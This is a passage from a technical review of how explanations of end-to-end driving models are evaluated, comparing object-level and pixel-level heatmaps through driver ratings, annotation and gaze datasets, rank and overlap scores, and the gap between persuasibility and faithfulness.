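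The test has an advantage over ratings because participants answer an ordinary question about driving and need no opinion about heatmaps, so a neat appearance can't raise an explanation's score. Zhang and colleagues also argue that later studies can compare new explanations with the scores from their study, whereas ratings depend too much on what else participants saw. That comparison works only if the later study uses the same images and similar drivers.

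Drivers disagree about which actions are available even when they see the whole image. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark with unusual obstacles in the road, three annotators listed every acceptable combination of speed and lane choice. Their lists were identical for 78.5 percent of 1,768 samples. They often disagreed about whether to stay in the lane or steer around the obstacle, and whether to slow down for something the car could pass safely. Agreement may be higher on BDD-3AA, because its labels are simpler and *CoLT-Drive* counted even one extra combination as disagreement, but a macro F1 of 1 is probably still unattainable. A researcher can estimate the highest achievable score by showing the same participants some whole images twice and computing the macro F1 between their first and second answers.

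Memory is another difficulty, because participants who see the same street again under a second explanation already know what the grey area hides. Showing the whole image after the partial ones prevents this only within a single explanation.

### Marking importance without seeing the explanation

People can also mark what matters before they see any heatmap, which is the stricter test of plausibility. Researchers can then reuse the annotations to score any number of explanations.

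In *Are All Objects Equal?*, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2017) had 18 people watch videos from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, in a driving simulator. Participants graded each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in every tenth frame from 1 (high importance) to 3 (low), according to how much attention they would have given it in real driving. Ohn-Bar and Trivedi chose three grades because a yes-or-no answer leaves no room for ambiguous cases and a continuous score would encourage guessing. They then took the median grade for each object. Only 293 of the 15,057 vehicles, many of which were parked, were highly important by this measure, compared with 267 of the 562 cyclists.

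*Rank2Tell* (Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most useful dataset of this kind for testing explanations. It has 116 clips of intersections, each about 20 seconds long, and five people annotated every clip. They drew a box around each object the car should pay attention to and graded its importance high, medium or low. An arrow showed them whether the car was about to turn left, turn right or go straight. They could watch only the previous four seconds, so they judged importance without knowing what happened next, as a driver has to.

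Sachdeva and colleagues report how often the five annotators agreed, grouped by the most common label for the object:

| Most common label | At least three of five agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Not important | 98.6% | 86.2% |
| Low | 61.7% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 66.2% | 6.0% |
| High | 88.2% | 28.4% |

People agree very well about which objects are unimportant and much less about the rest. Ohn-Bar and Trivedi found the same pattern. Sachdeva and colleagues also report an intra-class correlation of 0.92, which they describe as excellent agreement. This statistic is high if ratings vary much more between objects than between annotators. The unimportant objects, about three quarters of those in the dataset, probably account for much of the 0.92, but a heatmap is mostly about the other quarter.

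Measured agreement also depends on which annotators are counted. In their supplement, Sachdeva and colleagues repeat the analysis using only the annotators who marked the object as important. Complete agreement on low-importance objects then rises from 0.7 to 66.6 percent, probably mostly because an object that only one person marked counts as complete agreement under this rule. They use the same rule to produce the final labels, so a pedestrian marked by two of the five annotators is labelled important. They chose it because they would rather overestimate an object's importance than underestimate it.

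Some of the disagreement is systematic. Sachdeva and colleagues, like Ohn-Bar and Trivedi, found that importance labels were strongly related to years of driving experience. In one scene with a truck close by, two annotators gave no importance to a pedestrian who was crossing. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may reserve high importance for objects very near the car. The same heatmap could therefore match the labels of one group of drivers well and those of another poorly.

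Other datasets resolve annotators' disagreements before anyone can measure them. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On-Road Object Importance Estimation*, labelled 44,120 objects in KITTI videos, 5,052 of them as important. One experienced driver made the first labels, a second checked them, and a third joined the discussion if they disagreed. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a set of 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, had one initial annotator and two reviewers per image. It therefore reports no agreement statistic, and cautions that scores on subjective attributes are relative to the final labels, not to a human consensus. Labels resolved this way are convenient for training a model, but they hide what a researcher studying persuasibility most needs to know, how well one driver agrees with another. If two drivers' rankings correlate at 0.6, an explanation that correlates at 0.55 with one driver's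 ranking matches that driver about as well as another person does.

None of these datasets fits the BDD-3AA task exactly. Rank2Tell includes traffic lights and signs but no lane lines, so it would omit the yellow line that rules out steering left. Its annotators also knew where the car was going, whereas BDD-3AA requires an answer for all three actions. Asking what the driver should pay attention to is also different from asking what decides whether steering left is available. Anyone who wants independent annotations for BDD-3AA will probably have to collect them.

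### Driver gaze

Eye tracking produces much more data than manual annotation, and people don't have to explain which features matter. The best-known eye-tracking dataset for driving is Berkeley DeepDrive Attention (BDD-A), which Xia and colleagues built from 1,232 videos of braking events. The videos come from BDD-100K, also the source of BDD-3AA, so the two datasets show similar streets. In a laboratory, 45 people with more than a year of driving experience imagined that they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. At least four people watched each video, and Xia and colleagues combined and smoothed their gaze into one map per frame.

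Xia and colleagues give two reasons why gaze is an imperfect measure of importance. First, people can attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. A driver may keep track of a cyclist at the edge of the road this way. Second, drivers often look at sky, trees and buildings that are irrelevant to driving. Combining several viewers helps with both problems, since someone will probably look at the cyclist and few people will look at the same tree. It doesn't correct for the fact that gaze time partly measures how hard something is to interpret. A driver may need only a glance at a red light but several seconds to work out what a pedestrian is doing.

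Recording gaze in a laboratory also introduces error. *CoCAtt* (2021), which presents a rival dataset recorded in a driving simulator, calls laboratory gaze data less credible because the viewers were not driving. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) shows a BDD-A scene in which the attention map misses an approaching vehicle that deserved attention. An explanation study that used this map as its reference would lower a heatmap's score for correctly marking the vehicle.

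Gaze recorded in a real car comes from only one driver, so each moment yields a single gaze point. Xia and colleagues compared in-car and laboratory gaze maps for the same videos and found that the in-car maps covered significantly fewer cars, pedestrians and cyclists. In one case, the in-car map highlighted part of a building, while the laboratory map highlighted a car that had suddenly backed up. The difference in coverage may be why participants preferred the laboratory maps.

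To score an object-level explanation, a researcher has to turn the gaze map into a list of objects. *Where and What* (2022) does this for BDD-A and counts an average of 7.99 detected cars per frame, of which 3.39 attracted the driver's attention. Gaze can therefore rule out more than half the cars, but it can't be used to tell which of the remaining three or so matters most. According to *From Scene to Object* (2026), most gaze datasets still lack labels for individual objects. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) introduces a dataset with these labels, containing 373,488 pairs of face and road images from 35 drivers in real traffic. Because the recordings come from the car, they still have the problem of the single point of gaze.

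### Scores for overlap and rank

Human annotations and an explanation must be in the same form to be compared. If the annotation is a set of boxes, the usual score is intersection over union. Scoring a heatmap this way requires a threshold, such as keeping only the 10 percent of pixels with the highest values, and the choice of threshold can change which explanation scores highest.

Counting pixels also gives large objects most of the weight. Suppose people mark a car of 120,000 pixels and a traffic light of 1,000, and the explanation highlights only the car. The intersection over union is 120,000 / 121,000, or 0.99, even though the explanation leaves out the traffic light. Counting objects instead gives one out of two, or 0.5. For driving, counting objects is nearly always the better choice.

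Gaze maps are continuous, so researchers usually compare them with a heatmap by Pearson correlation across pixels or by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a gaze map *g* and a heatmap *h*, each scaled to add up to 1, the divergence is

KL = Σ_p *g*_p log(*g*_p / *h*_p)

A divergence of zero means that the maps are identical, and higher values mean worse agreement. The divergence is infinite if the heatmap gives zero importance to any pixel that people looked at. An object-level heatmap is zero everywhere outside its boxes, so the researcher has to smooth it first to avoid an infinite result when people looked elsewhere. Correlation can be calculated without this smoothing.

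Both scores need a baseline because drivers mostly look straight ahead. Xia and colleagues tested a fixed map that ignores the image and shows the average of all gaze in their training videos. It reached a correlation of 0.46 with human gaze, compared with 0.59 for their best model. On frames where gaze differed strongly from the clip's average, the figures fell to 0.36 and 0.44. A correlation of 0.45 between a heatmap and driver gaze might therefore mean only that the heatmap highlights the middle of the image.

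For graded or ranked objects, the natural score is a rank correlation. Spearman's version, for *n* objects without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*_i² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d*_i is the difference between the two ranks of object *i*. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 if there is no relation. With only three grades there are many ties, and the researcher should give tied objects their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation of the ranks.

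Spearman's ρ weights every position equally, so swapping the 14th and 15th objects lowers the score as much as swapping the first and second. In a crowded street, most objects are irrelevant and their order is arbitrary. It is better to rank only the objects that at least one person marked, or to also report the overlap between the model's top few objects and people's.

Unstable object rankings also pull the correlation with human ranks towards zero, even if the explanation is sensible on average. In the experiment by Panda and colleagues, only 14.6 percent of the top-three objects kept their exact rank across the three runs, and an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. Averaging the importance scores over several runs before ranking can reduce this variation.

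### Measures without participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and *Comprehensive Evaluation* ends with a plan to find a method that does without them. In *CROCODILE*, Zhang and colleagues use the objectification degree (OD), which is the share of a heatmap's total importance that falls on driving-related objects:

OD = Σ_{*p* in objects} Imp(*p*) / Σ_{all *p*} Imp(*p*)

Imp(*p*) is the importance of pixel *p*, and "objects" means all pixels that belong to an annotated object. If a heatmap's scores add up to 50 and those inside the objects add up to 20, the objectification degree is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues justify both this measure and object-level explanations by the role of objects in human perception.

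The measure is repeatable and takes little compute, so it is easy to run after every round of training. It reliably detects heatmaps that assign high importance to the sky. But it doesn't distinguish between objects. On the yellow-line street, a heatmap that puts all its importance on a parked car across the road gets a perfect 1, the same as one that marks the line. Object-level explanations always get a 1 because they have no scores outside the objects, so the measure can't compare them with each other or fairly with pixel-level ones.

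The objectification degree also depends on how much of the image the objects fill. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has an objectification degree equal to the objects' share of the area, which might be 0.05 on an empty road and 0.6 in dense traffic. Researchers should therefore compare methods on the same images and report the uniform heatmap's value as a baseline.

A newer option is to use a language model instead of human annotators. *SA-OOSC* (2025), which concerns compressing road images for transmission, uses a model that accepts images to grade every object's importance from 1 to 3. The prompt includes the car's path and relevant traffic signs as criteria, but also a rule that the closest objects get a 3 and the farthest a 1. A persuasibility test based on these labels would partly measure agreement with that distance rule. Occlusion tends to favour large, nearby objects, so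 the labels would inflate its score. Ohn-Bar and Trivedi's human participants, by contrast, gave objects close to the car every level of importance.

### One scene, five objects, two explanations

An invented scene shows how far these scores can diverge. A double yellow line runs along the left of the lane, and a van blocks the lane on the right. The car ahead is far enough away to allow accelerating, the traffic light is green, and a pedestrian is on the pavement. The correct answers are that the driver can accelerate but can't go left or right. A group of drivers has ranked the objects by how much attention each deserves, without seeing any explanation. Explanation A is object-level, while Explanation B is pixel-level and spreads a fifth of its importance thinly over road and sky.

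| Object | Drivers' rank | A: score | A: rank | B: score | B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Yellow line | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Van on the right | 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Traffic light | 4 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 5 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.06 | 5 |
| Everything else | – | 0 | – | 0.20 | – |

For the rank correlation, A's differences from the drivers' ranks are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 2, and their squares add up to 22. This gives ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. B's ranking differs from the drivers' only in the order of the van and the traffic light, so the squares add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

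For the action-reproduction test, assume that participants can recognise each object from a single cell of its own. A's first cell reveals the yellow line, so the participant rules out steering left but thinks the right is clear, and gets two of the three answers right. The second cell reveals the van, and all three answers are right from then on. A's total over the four steps is 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11 out of 12. B's first cell reveals the distant car, which doesn't rule out any action, so only the answer for accelerating is right. The yellow line raises this to two, the traffic light adds nothing, and the fourth cell reveals the van, for a total of 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8. A real study would compute macro F1 over many scenes, but A would still score higher if most scenes were like this one.

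| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers over four steps (of 12) | 11 | 8 |
| Rank correlation | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Overlap of the top three objects | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the top two objects | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Objectification degree | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Explanation A is more persuasive by the action-reproduction test and the objectification degree, and explanation B is more persuasive by the rank correlation. They tie on top-three overlap, because each explanation's top three shares two objects with the drivers' top three, out of four distinct objects across both lists. B has a much higher overlap when only the top two objects are compared.

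These numbers are all correct. The drivers ranked the car ahead first because they would watch it, although it doesn't affect any of the three answers. A marks the objects that determine the answers, and B marks the ones drivers watch. If the researcher had asked which objects determine the available actions, the drivers would probably have ranked the line and the van highest, and A would have scored higher than B on rank correlation too. A claim that one explanation is more persuasive than another is incomplete unless it states the score used and the question people were asked.

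### What to fix in advance

With this many scores available, a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the data can nearly always find one that gives a favourable result. Researchers should therefore choose the main score, the wording of the question, and any threshold or number of top objects before the study starts.

**Participants.** The 2023 study had eight participants and *Comprehensive Evaluation* had five, all with driving licences. In *Comprehensive Evaluation*, at least three people judged each instance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of three has a standard error of about 0.6. This is precise enough to compare methods over many scenes, but not to judge a single heatmap well. A study should record participants' driving experience, because it affects what they consider important. The analysis should also account for many ratings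 coming from the same few people. Xia and colleagues report a p-value of 10⁻²⁹ for their preference result, which is roughly what a test would give if it treated all 736 choices as independent, but those choices came from only 32 people.

**Blinding to the model's prediction.** Participants need to know which output a heatmap explains, for example whether steering left is available, but not what the model predicted. Someone who learns that the model would steer across a double yellow line will probably rate the heatmap lower because the decision is bad. Blinding also matters for later comparing ratings between correct and incorrect predictions.

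**Order of display.** Participants have to make their independent annotations before they see any heatmap. Ratings should start with a few practice heatmaps, from very good to very bad, so that participants settle on how to use the scale. Each participant should then see the methods in a different random order. In the action-reproduction test, ideally nobody sees the same street under two explanations. The 2023 study compared nine explanations with eight participants, so it had too few people to use a different participant for each explanation of a street. Studies of this size can give each person different streets for different explanations and rotate the assignment across participants.

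Showing each participant some heatmaps twice, well apart, measures how consistent their ratings are. If a person's two ratings of the same heatmap typically differ by a point, it takes a great many scenes to distinguish a 0.2-point difference between methods from noise.

Participants should also judge baseline heatmaps that contain no information about the model, without knowing which ones these are. Xia and colleagues' average gaze map would work for pixel-level explanations. For object-level explanations, a researcher could colour each box by its size, with the largest in red. If drivers rate these size-based heatmaps as highly as the occlusion heatmaps, they may be responding to box size alone.

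## What the measurements on driving models showed

The Nagoya group compared object-level and pixel-level explanations of driving models in two studies with licensed drivers. Object-level explanations did better in both the heatmap ratings and the action-reproduction test. Participants clearly preferred them in the ratings, but only a handful of people took part. The lead in the reproduction test is small enough that it could be due to chance.

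### The 2023 study

Zhang and colleagues showed eight drivers nine sets of explanations from six models. Three sets were Grad-CAM heatmaps for the image-based networks LRCN-18, LRCN-50 and 3D-CNN, and three were occlusion heatmaps for the same networks. The other three sets explained the object-based models, which take a list of objects as input.

For each image-based network, the object-level explanation scored higher than the pixel-level one on both measures. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both explanations describe the same network.

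The object-based models were less accurate, but their explanations scored slightly higher on average than the occlusion heatmaps, again on both measures. Zhang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They think an image contains many features that help a network predict, some of which people find incomprehensible or unacceptable.

An object-based model receives only vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, lane lines and similar objects, so its explanation can't mark anything a driver would consider absurd. A simpler possibility, then, is that participants would have approved of its heatmaps even if the model weighed those objects badly. The comparison also changes the explanation method along with the input, since the researchers explained the object-based models with LIME and the image-based ones with occlusion. In later work on the trade-off, Zhang and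 colleagues found no solid support for it in *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models* but did report one in *CROCODILE*.

Whatever the reason, a high persuasibility score is poor evidence that a model predicts well.

### The 2024 study

For *Comprehensive Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues dropped the object-based models and had five drivers judge 12 sets of explanations from three networks and four methods. The last column shows how far the object-level explanation was ahead of the best pixel-level one.

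| Measure and network | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Saliency | Object-level | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (1–5), LRCN-18 | 3.25 | 3.31 | 3.43 | 4.20 | 0.77 |
| Rating (1–5), LRCN-50 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.99 | 3.52 | 0.53 |
| Rating (1–5), 3D-CNN | 3.20 | 3.17 | 3.24 | 3.82 | 0.58 |
| Reproduction (macro F1, %), LRCN-18 | 73.68 | 73.07 | 72.60 | 74.55 | 0.87 |
| Reproduction (macro F1, %), LRCN-50 | 71.89 | 72.90 | 73.45 | 75.14 | 1.69 |
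| Reproduction (macro F1, %), 3D-CNN | 73.93 | 72.45 | 73.00 | 75.74 | 1.81 |

The object-level explanation ranks first in all six rows. The paper reports the leads in the reproduction test as percentages, but they are percentage points.

For each network, the ratings of the three pixel-level methods lie within 0.25 points of each other, and the object-level lead is two to eight times as large as that spread. In the reproduction test, the pixel-level scores for a network differ by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points, which is about the size of the object-level lead. Grad-CAM scores highest of the three pixel-level methods for LRCN-18 and 3D-CNN but lowest for LRCN-50. Either different methods suit different networks, or chance can move these scores by a point or more.

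Object-level explanations score higher than pixel-level ones on both measures, but the two measures otherwise show little agreement. Of the three object-level explanations, the one for LRCN-18 has the highest rating and the lowest reproduction score. Across the nine pixel-level sets, the correlation between rating and reproduction score is about 0.2. If both tests measure persuasibility, they seem to measure different parts of it.

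The ratings also depend considerably on the network. All four methods received their lowest rating on LRCN-50. The object-level rating fell by 0.68 between LRCN-18 and LRCN-50, about as much as object-level ratings exceeded pixel-level ones. The boxes look the same for both networks and only their colours differ, so participants were probably responding to which objects the heatmap marked as important. This mildly supports using ratings as a measure.

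### How far five drivers can take us

The human measures don't prove the advantage of object-level explanations, although the abstract of the 2024 paper says that the evaluation "proves" it. The paper draws 95 percent confidence bands around its faithfulness curves but gives no intervals or significance tests for the ratings or reproduction scores. It also doesn't state how many scenes the participants judged.

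The object-level method came first for all three networks, which is some evidence that it is better. If all four methods were equally good, the probability of this would be (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. But this calculation treats the three networks as independent trials, and the same five people judged all of them. If two of them happened to like coloured boxes, they would raise the object-level score for every network.

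Rating more scenes would not solve this problem. Suppose the preference for object-level heatmaps varies across drivers with a standard deviation of 0.5 rating points. The average preference of five drivers then has a standard error of 0.5/√5, or 0.22, even if each driver rates thousands of heatmaps. With so few drivers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.62 points either way. The lead of 0.77 for LRCN-18 would exceed that margin, but the leads of 0.53 and 0.58 would not. If the standard deviation were only 0.3 points, the margin would be 0.37 and all three leads would exceed it. The published averages are not enough to tell which standard deviation is closer to the truth.

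The limit is clearer with a sign test, which only counts how many people prefer each format. Even if all five drivers preferred the object-level heatmaps, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight drivers, as in the 2023 study, a unanimous preference would give 0.008. Reporting each participant's average for each method would therefore make these studies much more informative without extra experiments.

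A convincing study of the ratings could be small. If the true preference is half a point and drivers differ by half a point, about ten participants give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. The participants would still need to have different amounts of driving experience.

The choice of scenes adds further error to the reproduction test. With 100 scenes, a macro F1 near 75 percent has a standard error of roughly two to three points. Showing the same scenes for every method cancels part of this error, but probably not enough to make a lead of 0.87 points reliable.

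### A baseline for the reproduction test

A reproduction score of 75 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative heatmap would score. Zhang and colleagues don't report that baseline, but it can be roughly calculated from the label counts in BDD-3AA.

Suppose a participant always answers that an action is available, and that it really is available in a share *p* of the scenes. Precision is then *p* and recall is 1, so

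F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

This averages about 68 percent over the three actions, the same as for a driving model that ignores the image. The object-level explanations are 6 to 7 points higher, and the pixel-level ones are 4 to 6 points higher.

The test has people treat grey areas as empty, which pushes them towards this constant answer and makes it a natural baseline. A heatmap scores above it only when its cells reveal something that blocks an action, such as a solid line or a van in the next lane.

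Most mistakes should therefore go in one direction, with participants calling a blocked action available. If all of them do, we can estimate how often the cells gave the obstruction away. Let *q* be the share of blocked actions that participants recognise as blocked from the partial image. Then

F1 = 2*p* / (2*p* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*))

The score equals the baseline when *q* = 0 and is perfect when *q* = 1. The average reproduction score was 73.0 percent for pixel-level explanations and 75.1 percent for object-level ones. If *q* is the same for all three actions, these averages correspond to a *q* of about 0.24 and 0.33. Participants would then have noticed only about a quarter of the blocked actions with pixel-level explanations and a third with object-level ones. If the difference is real, it is more useful than the two-point gap in macro F1 suggests.

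The weak point in this calculation is that the 68 percent comes from the dataset's labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared the answers for partial images with the participants' own answers for whole images. The participants may have been more or less permissive than the people who labelled the clips. If they thought steering left was available in 45 percent of scenes and steering right in 50 percent, the constant answer would score 74.5 percent, the same as the object-level explanation for LRCN-18. If those figures were only 30 and 35 percent, it would score 64 percent. The researchers could settle this by scoring the constant answer against the participants' whole-image answers, which they already have.

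They could also report each action separately. Accelerating is available so often that its F1 is close to 95 percent almost regardless of what anyone sees. The group's own driving models have the same problem. In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models*, Zhang and colleagues' main model has F1 scores of 94.53 percent for accelerating, 62.54 for steering left and 65.24 for steering right. Its score for accelerating is slightly worse than it would get by always answering "available". If accelerating also contributes nothing to the differences in the reproduction test, 3D-CNN's lead of 1.81 points comes from an average lead of about 2.7 points on the two steering actions.

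### Box size and familiar format

Even if a larger study confirmed the preference, it would not be clear what participants preferred. Zhang and colleagues suggest that box size may have produced their result, because occlusion favours large, nearby objects. They conclude that occlusion "naturally has high persuasibility in driving tasks". If they are right, the ratings partly reflect a property of occlusion that would appear with almost any network.

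Participants may also have liked the format. A coloured box around a car is tidy and resembles the dashboard displays that show surrounding vehicles in some cars. A Grad-CAM blob takes more effort to interpret. A driver could reasonably give the box a 4 and the blob a 3 even if both pointed to the same car. The good ratings for the object-based models don't rule this out, because those explanations used boxes too.

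Researchers could separate the effect of format from that of content by drawing a pixel-level explanation as boxes. They would add up the integrated-gradients scores inside each object's box, divide by the box's area so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size, and colour the box by the result. If drivers rated these boxes at about 3.8, like the occlusion boxes, the format would explain most of the preference. If the ratings stayed near 3.1, drivers would be responding to which objects occlusion picks out.

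A preference for boxes does not show that people agree with the model about which features are important. That may not matter much to someone designing an in-car display, because a format that people can read at a glance is useful in itself.

### Later studies

No replication or larger version of the object-against-pixel comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The 2024 study is only a partial replication of the 2023 one. It comes from the same group and uses the same dataset, network designs and tests.

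The group's later rating experiment, in *CROCODILE*, compared three networks, all with pixel-level heatmaps. Five drivers gave them average ratings of 2.48, 2.70 and 3.44. The researchers trained each network only once because of the cost, so part of the difference may come from chance variation between training runs. Still, the 0.96-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings is larger than any lead objects had over pixels in the 2024 study. This suggests that the choice of network can affect ratings at least as much as the choice between objects and pixels.

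Recent studies have included more people but measured different things. *UniDrive* (2026) presents a model that explains road risks in words. In its evaluation, 25 licensed drivers saw the model's explanations and Video-LLaMA's side by side in random order. They chose the more useful one, the more accurate one and the system they would rather trust in their own car. They preferred UniDrive more than 74 percent of the time on every question, and 82 percent on trust. This is a better sample than five people, although all were between 20 and 32 and had responded to campus advertisements. But the result only shows which of the two systems people preferred, and both could have relied on features that the drivers would consider irrelevant.

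In *Immersive Explainability* (2025), a study of robot navigation, participants in virtual reality ranked objects by their importance to the robot's learned policy. Their average ranking score was 0.52 (SD 0.11) when they saw an explanation and 0.42 (SD 0.12) when they did not. The improvement is substantial, amounting to most of a standard deviation, but people reached about four fifths of the higher score without any explanation, presumably by guessing from the scene. The driving studies lack this control and need it, because a driver who agrees with a heatmap may already have expected the nearest obstacle to matter.

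The robot study also asked participants how plausible the visualizations were. Their answers differed significantly depending on whether the display included lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Plausibility ratings can therefore depend on what else is on the screen, which is another reason to be careful about comparing boxes with blobs.

Work on newer driving models has mostly measured the models without studying people's judgments. Panda and colleagues report that vehicles and pedestrians in the car's path had the most influence on the planned trajectory "as expected", but they were referring to their own expectation. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) describes earlier attribution work on driving as dealing with simplified classification models. The Nagoya networks, which give three yes-or-no answers, fit that description. Nobody seems to have tested whether drivers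 also prefer object-level explanations for a model that plans a whole trajectory. The 3,062 edited image pairs that Panda and colleagues made would be a good starting point, since drivers could rank the objects in the original images without seeing how much each one had changed the trajectory.

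## Why agreement does not show that an explanation is faithful

Suppose a study with a hundred drivers confirmed that people prefer object-level heatmaps. It would still leave open whether those heatmaps are true of the model, because the drivers only compared the heatmap with the road. Three lists of scores for the objects in a scene make the gap clear:

- *H* = (*h*₁, …, *h*_d) is how much each object matters according to people.
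- *E* = (*e*₁, …, *e*_d) is how much each object matters according to the explanation.
- *M* = (*m*₁, …, *m*_d) is how much the model's output depends on each object.

Persuasibility, as the driving studies measure it, compares the features an explanation highlights (*E*) with the features people think matter (*H*), while faithfulness compares *E* with the features the model actually relies on (*M*). A safety engineer often wants to compare *H* with *M*, to learn whether the model relies on the same features a driver would, but a rating study can't show this because it never measures *M*.

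*M* is also the hardest of the three to obtain, because it takes experiments on the model. Writing it as one number per object assumes that each object contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption and do not endorse. This assumption fails, for example, for the two cars that block the same lane. The argument here requires only that the output depended on some things more than others.

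### A heatmap that never consults the model

A program could use a car detector to find the nearest car in the camera image and colour it red, without ever running the driving model. Drivers would probably rate its heatmaps highly, since the nearest car usually matters.

If we replace the driving model with one that relies on shop signs, or with an untrained network, *M* changes completely, but the heatmap and its rating stay the same. The rating therefore contains no information about *M*.

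Real explanation methods do run the model, so agreement with people can be some evidence of faithfulness, to the extent that drivers are more likely to agree with a faithful heatmap than with an unfaithful one. If a method has no built-in bias towards features that people favour, and its heatmaps still match drivers' judgements, the model's reliance on those features is a reasonable explanation. But occlusion does have such a bias, towards large, nearby objects, so it partly behaves like the nearest-car program. One way to detect this is to give the network random weights and see whether the heatmap changes. If it doesn't, the method explains nothing about the model, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes.

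### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017) drew this distinction before the driving studies, separating descriptive explanations from persuasive ones in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience.

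Herman worried that human evaluation would push the whole field towards persuasive explanations. People trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, people can give an explanation a high score because it repeats their error. Researchers then publish the methods that score well and others copy them, which amplifies the effect even if nobody intends to mislead users.

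Herman's paper reports no experiments, but as a remedy it proposes building the explanation in two steps. Researchers would first make the explanation as faithful as possible and test its faithfulness without involving people. They would then adapt it to users, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10. This lets them measure how much the second step reduces faithfulness. For a driving heatmap, the second step might be to show only the three highest-scoring objects.

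Jacovi and Goldberg, who took the distinction partly from Herman, are stricter and hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness. They reason that anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out testing explanations against reference answers supplied by people, because an explanation must account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct outputs.

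Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people do a task. They describe an invented system that explains a language model by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted and so make better decisions, although the highlighting never reflects what the model used. A driving version could colour a random car when the model is right and a random patch of sky when it is wrong. Passengers could use it to spot errors, but an engineer who took it as an account of the model would look for faults in the wrong place.

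Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks and kinds of input instead of demanding perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs. A heatmap method might be faithful enough for clear roads but not for crowded intersections. Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that persuades a judge using a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

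### When the model resembles a driver

One could object that the untrained network is an unfair example, because a model trained on human driving may well have learned to rely on what people rely on. On this view, if *M* and *E* both resemble *H*, then *E* should resemble *M*.

This inference is much weaker than it sounds. In the following invented scene, the drivers' scores resemble both the explanation and the model:

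| Object | *H* (drivers) | *E* (explanation) | *M* (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow line | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Van on the right | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between *E* and *H* is high, at 0.71, and the correlation between *H* and *M* is the same, but the correlation between *E* and *M* is exactly zero. The heatmap marks the yellow line, which the model does not use, and leaves out the van, which the model does use. Drivers consider both fairly important, so they partly agree with the heatmap and would partly agree with the model.

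The general rule comes from geometry. Subtract the average from each list, treat the results as arrows, and the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If *E* lies 46 degrees to one side of *H* and *M* lies 46 degrees to the other, *E* and *M* are about 91 degrees apart, which is a correlation of −0.02. Writing *a* for corr(*E*, *H*) and *b* for corr(*H*, *M*), the lowest possible value is

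corr(*E*, *M*) ≥ *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

| *a* = *b* | Lowest possible corr(*E*, *M*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 |

The bound is above zero only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. For example, if a heatmap correlates with drivers' judgements at 0.5, the model must correlate with those judgements at more than 0.87 to guarantee a positive correlation between heatmap and model. The same bound holds for Spearman's rank correlation.

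These are worst cases. If the heatmap's departures from human judgement are unrelated to the model's, corr(*E*, *M*) equals *ab*, which is 0.49 when *a* and *b* are both 0.7. But a program that never runs the model could also reach 0.49, because it and the model both resemble people. A moderate correlation between an explanation and a human-like model therefore does not show that the explanation captures anything specific to the model. A researcher can check for this by also scoring the nearest-car heatmap against *M* and measuring how much better the real explanation does.

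In the same framework, a perfect explanation has *E* equal to *M*, so *a* equals *b* and the heatmap agrees with people exactly as much as the model does. If a model's true correlation with drivers is 0.4, an explanation that scores 0.8 can't be fully faithful, and a method that raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8 has moved it away from the true value. So when two methods explain the same network, as in the comparison of objects with pixels, the less faithful one may score higher.

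### Shortcuts in driving models

How closely a driving model resembles a driver is an empirical question, and there are good reasons not to assume a close resemblance. Many driving models learn by imitation, which means they are trained to predict an expert driver's actions from sensor data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can go wrong.

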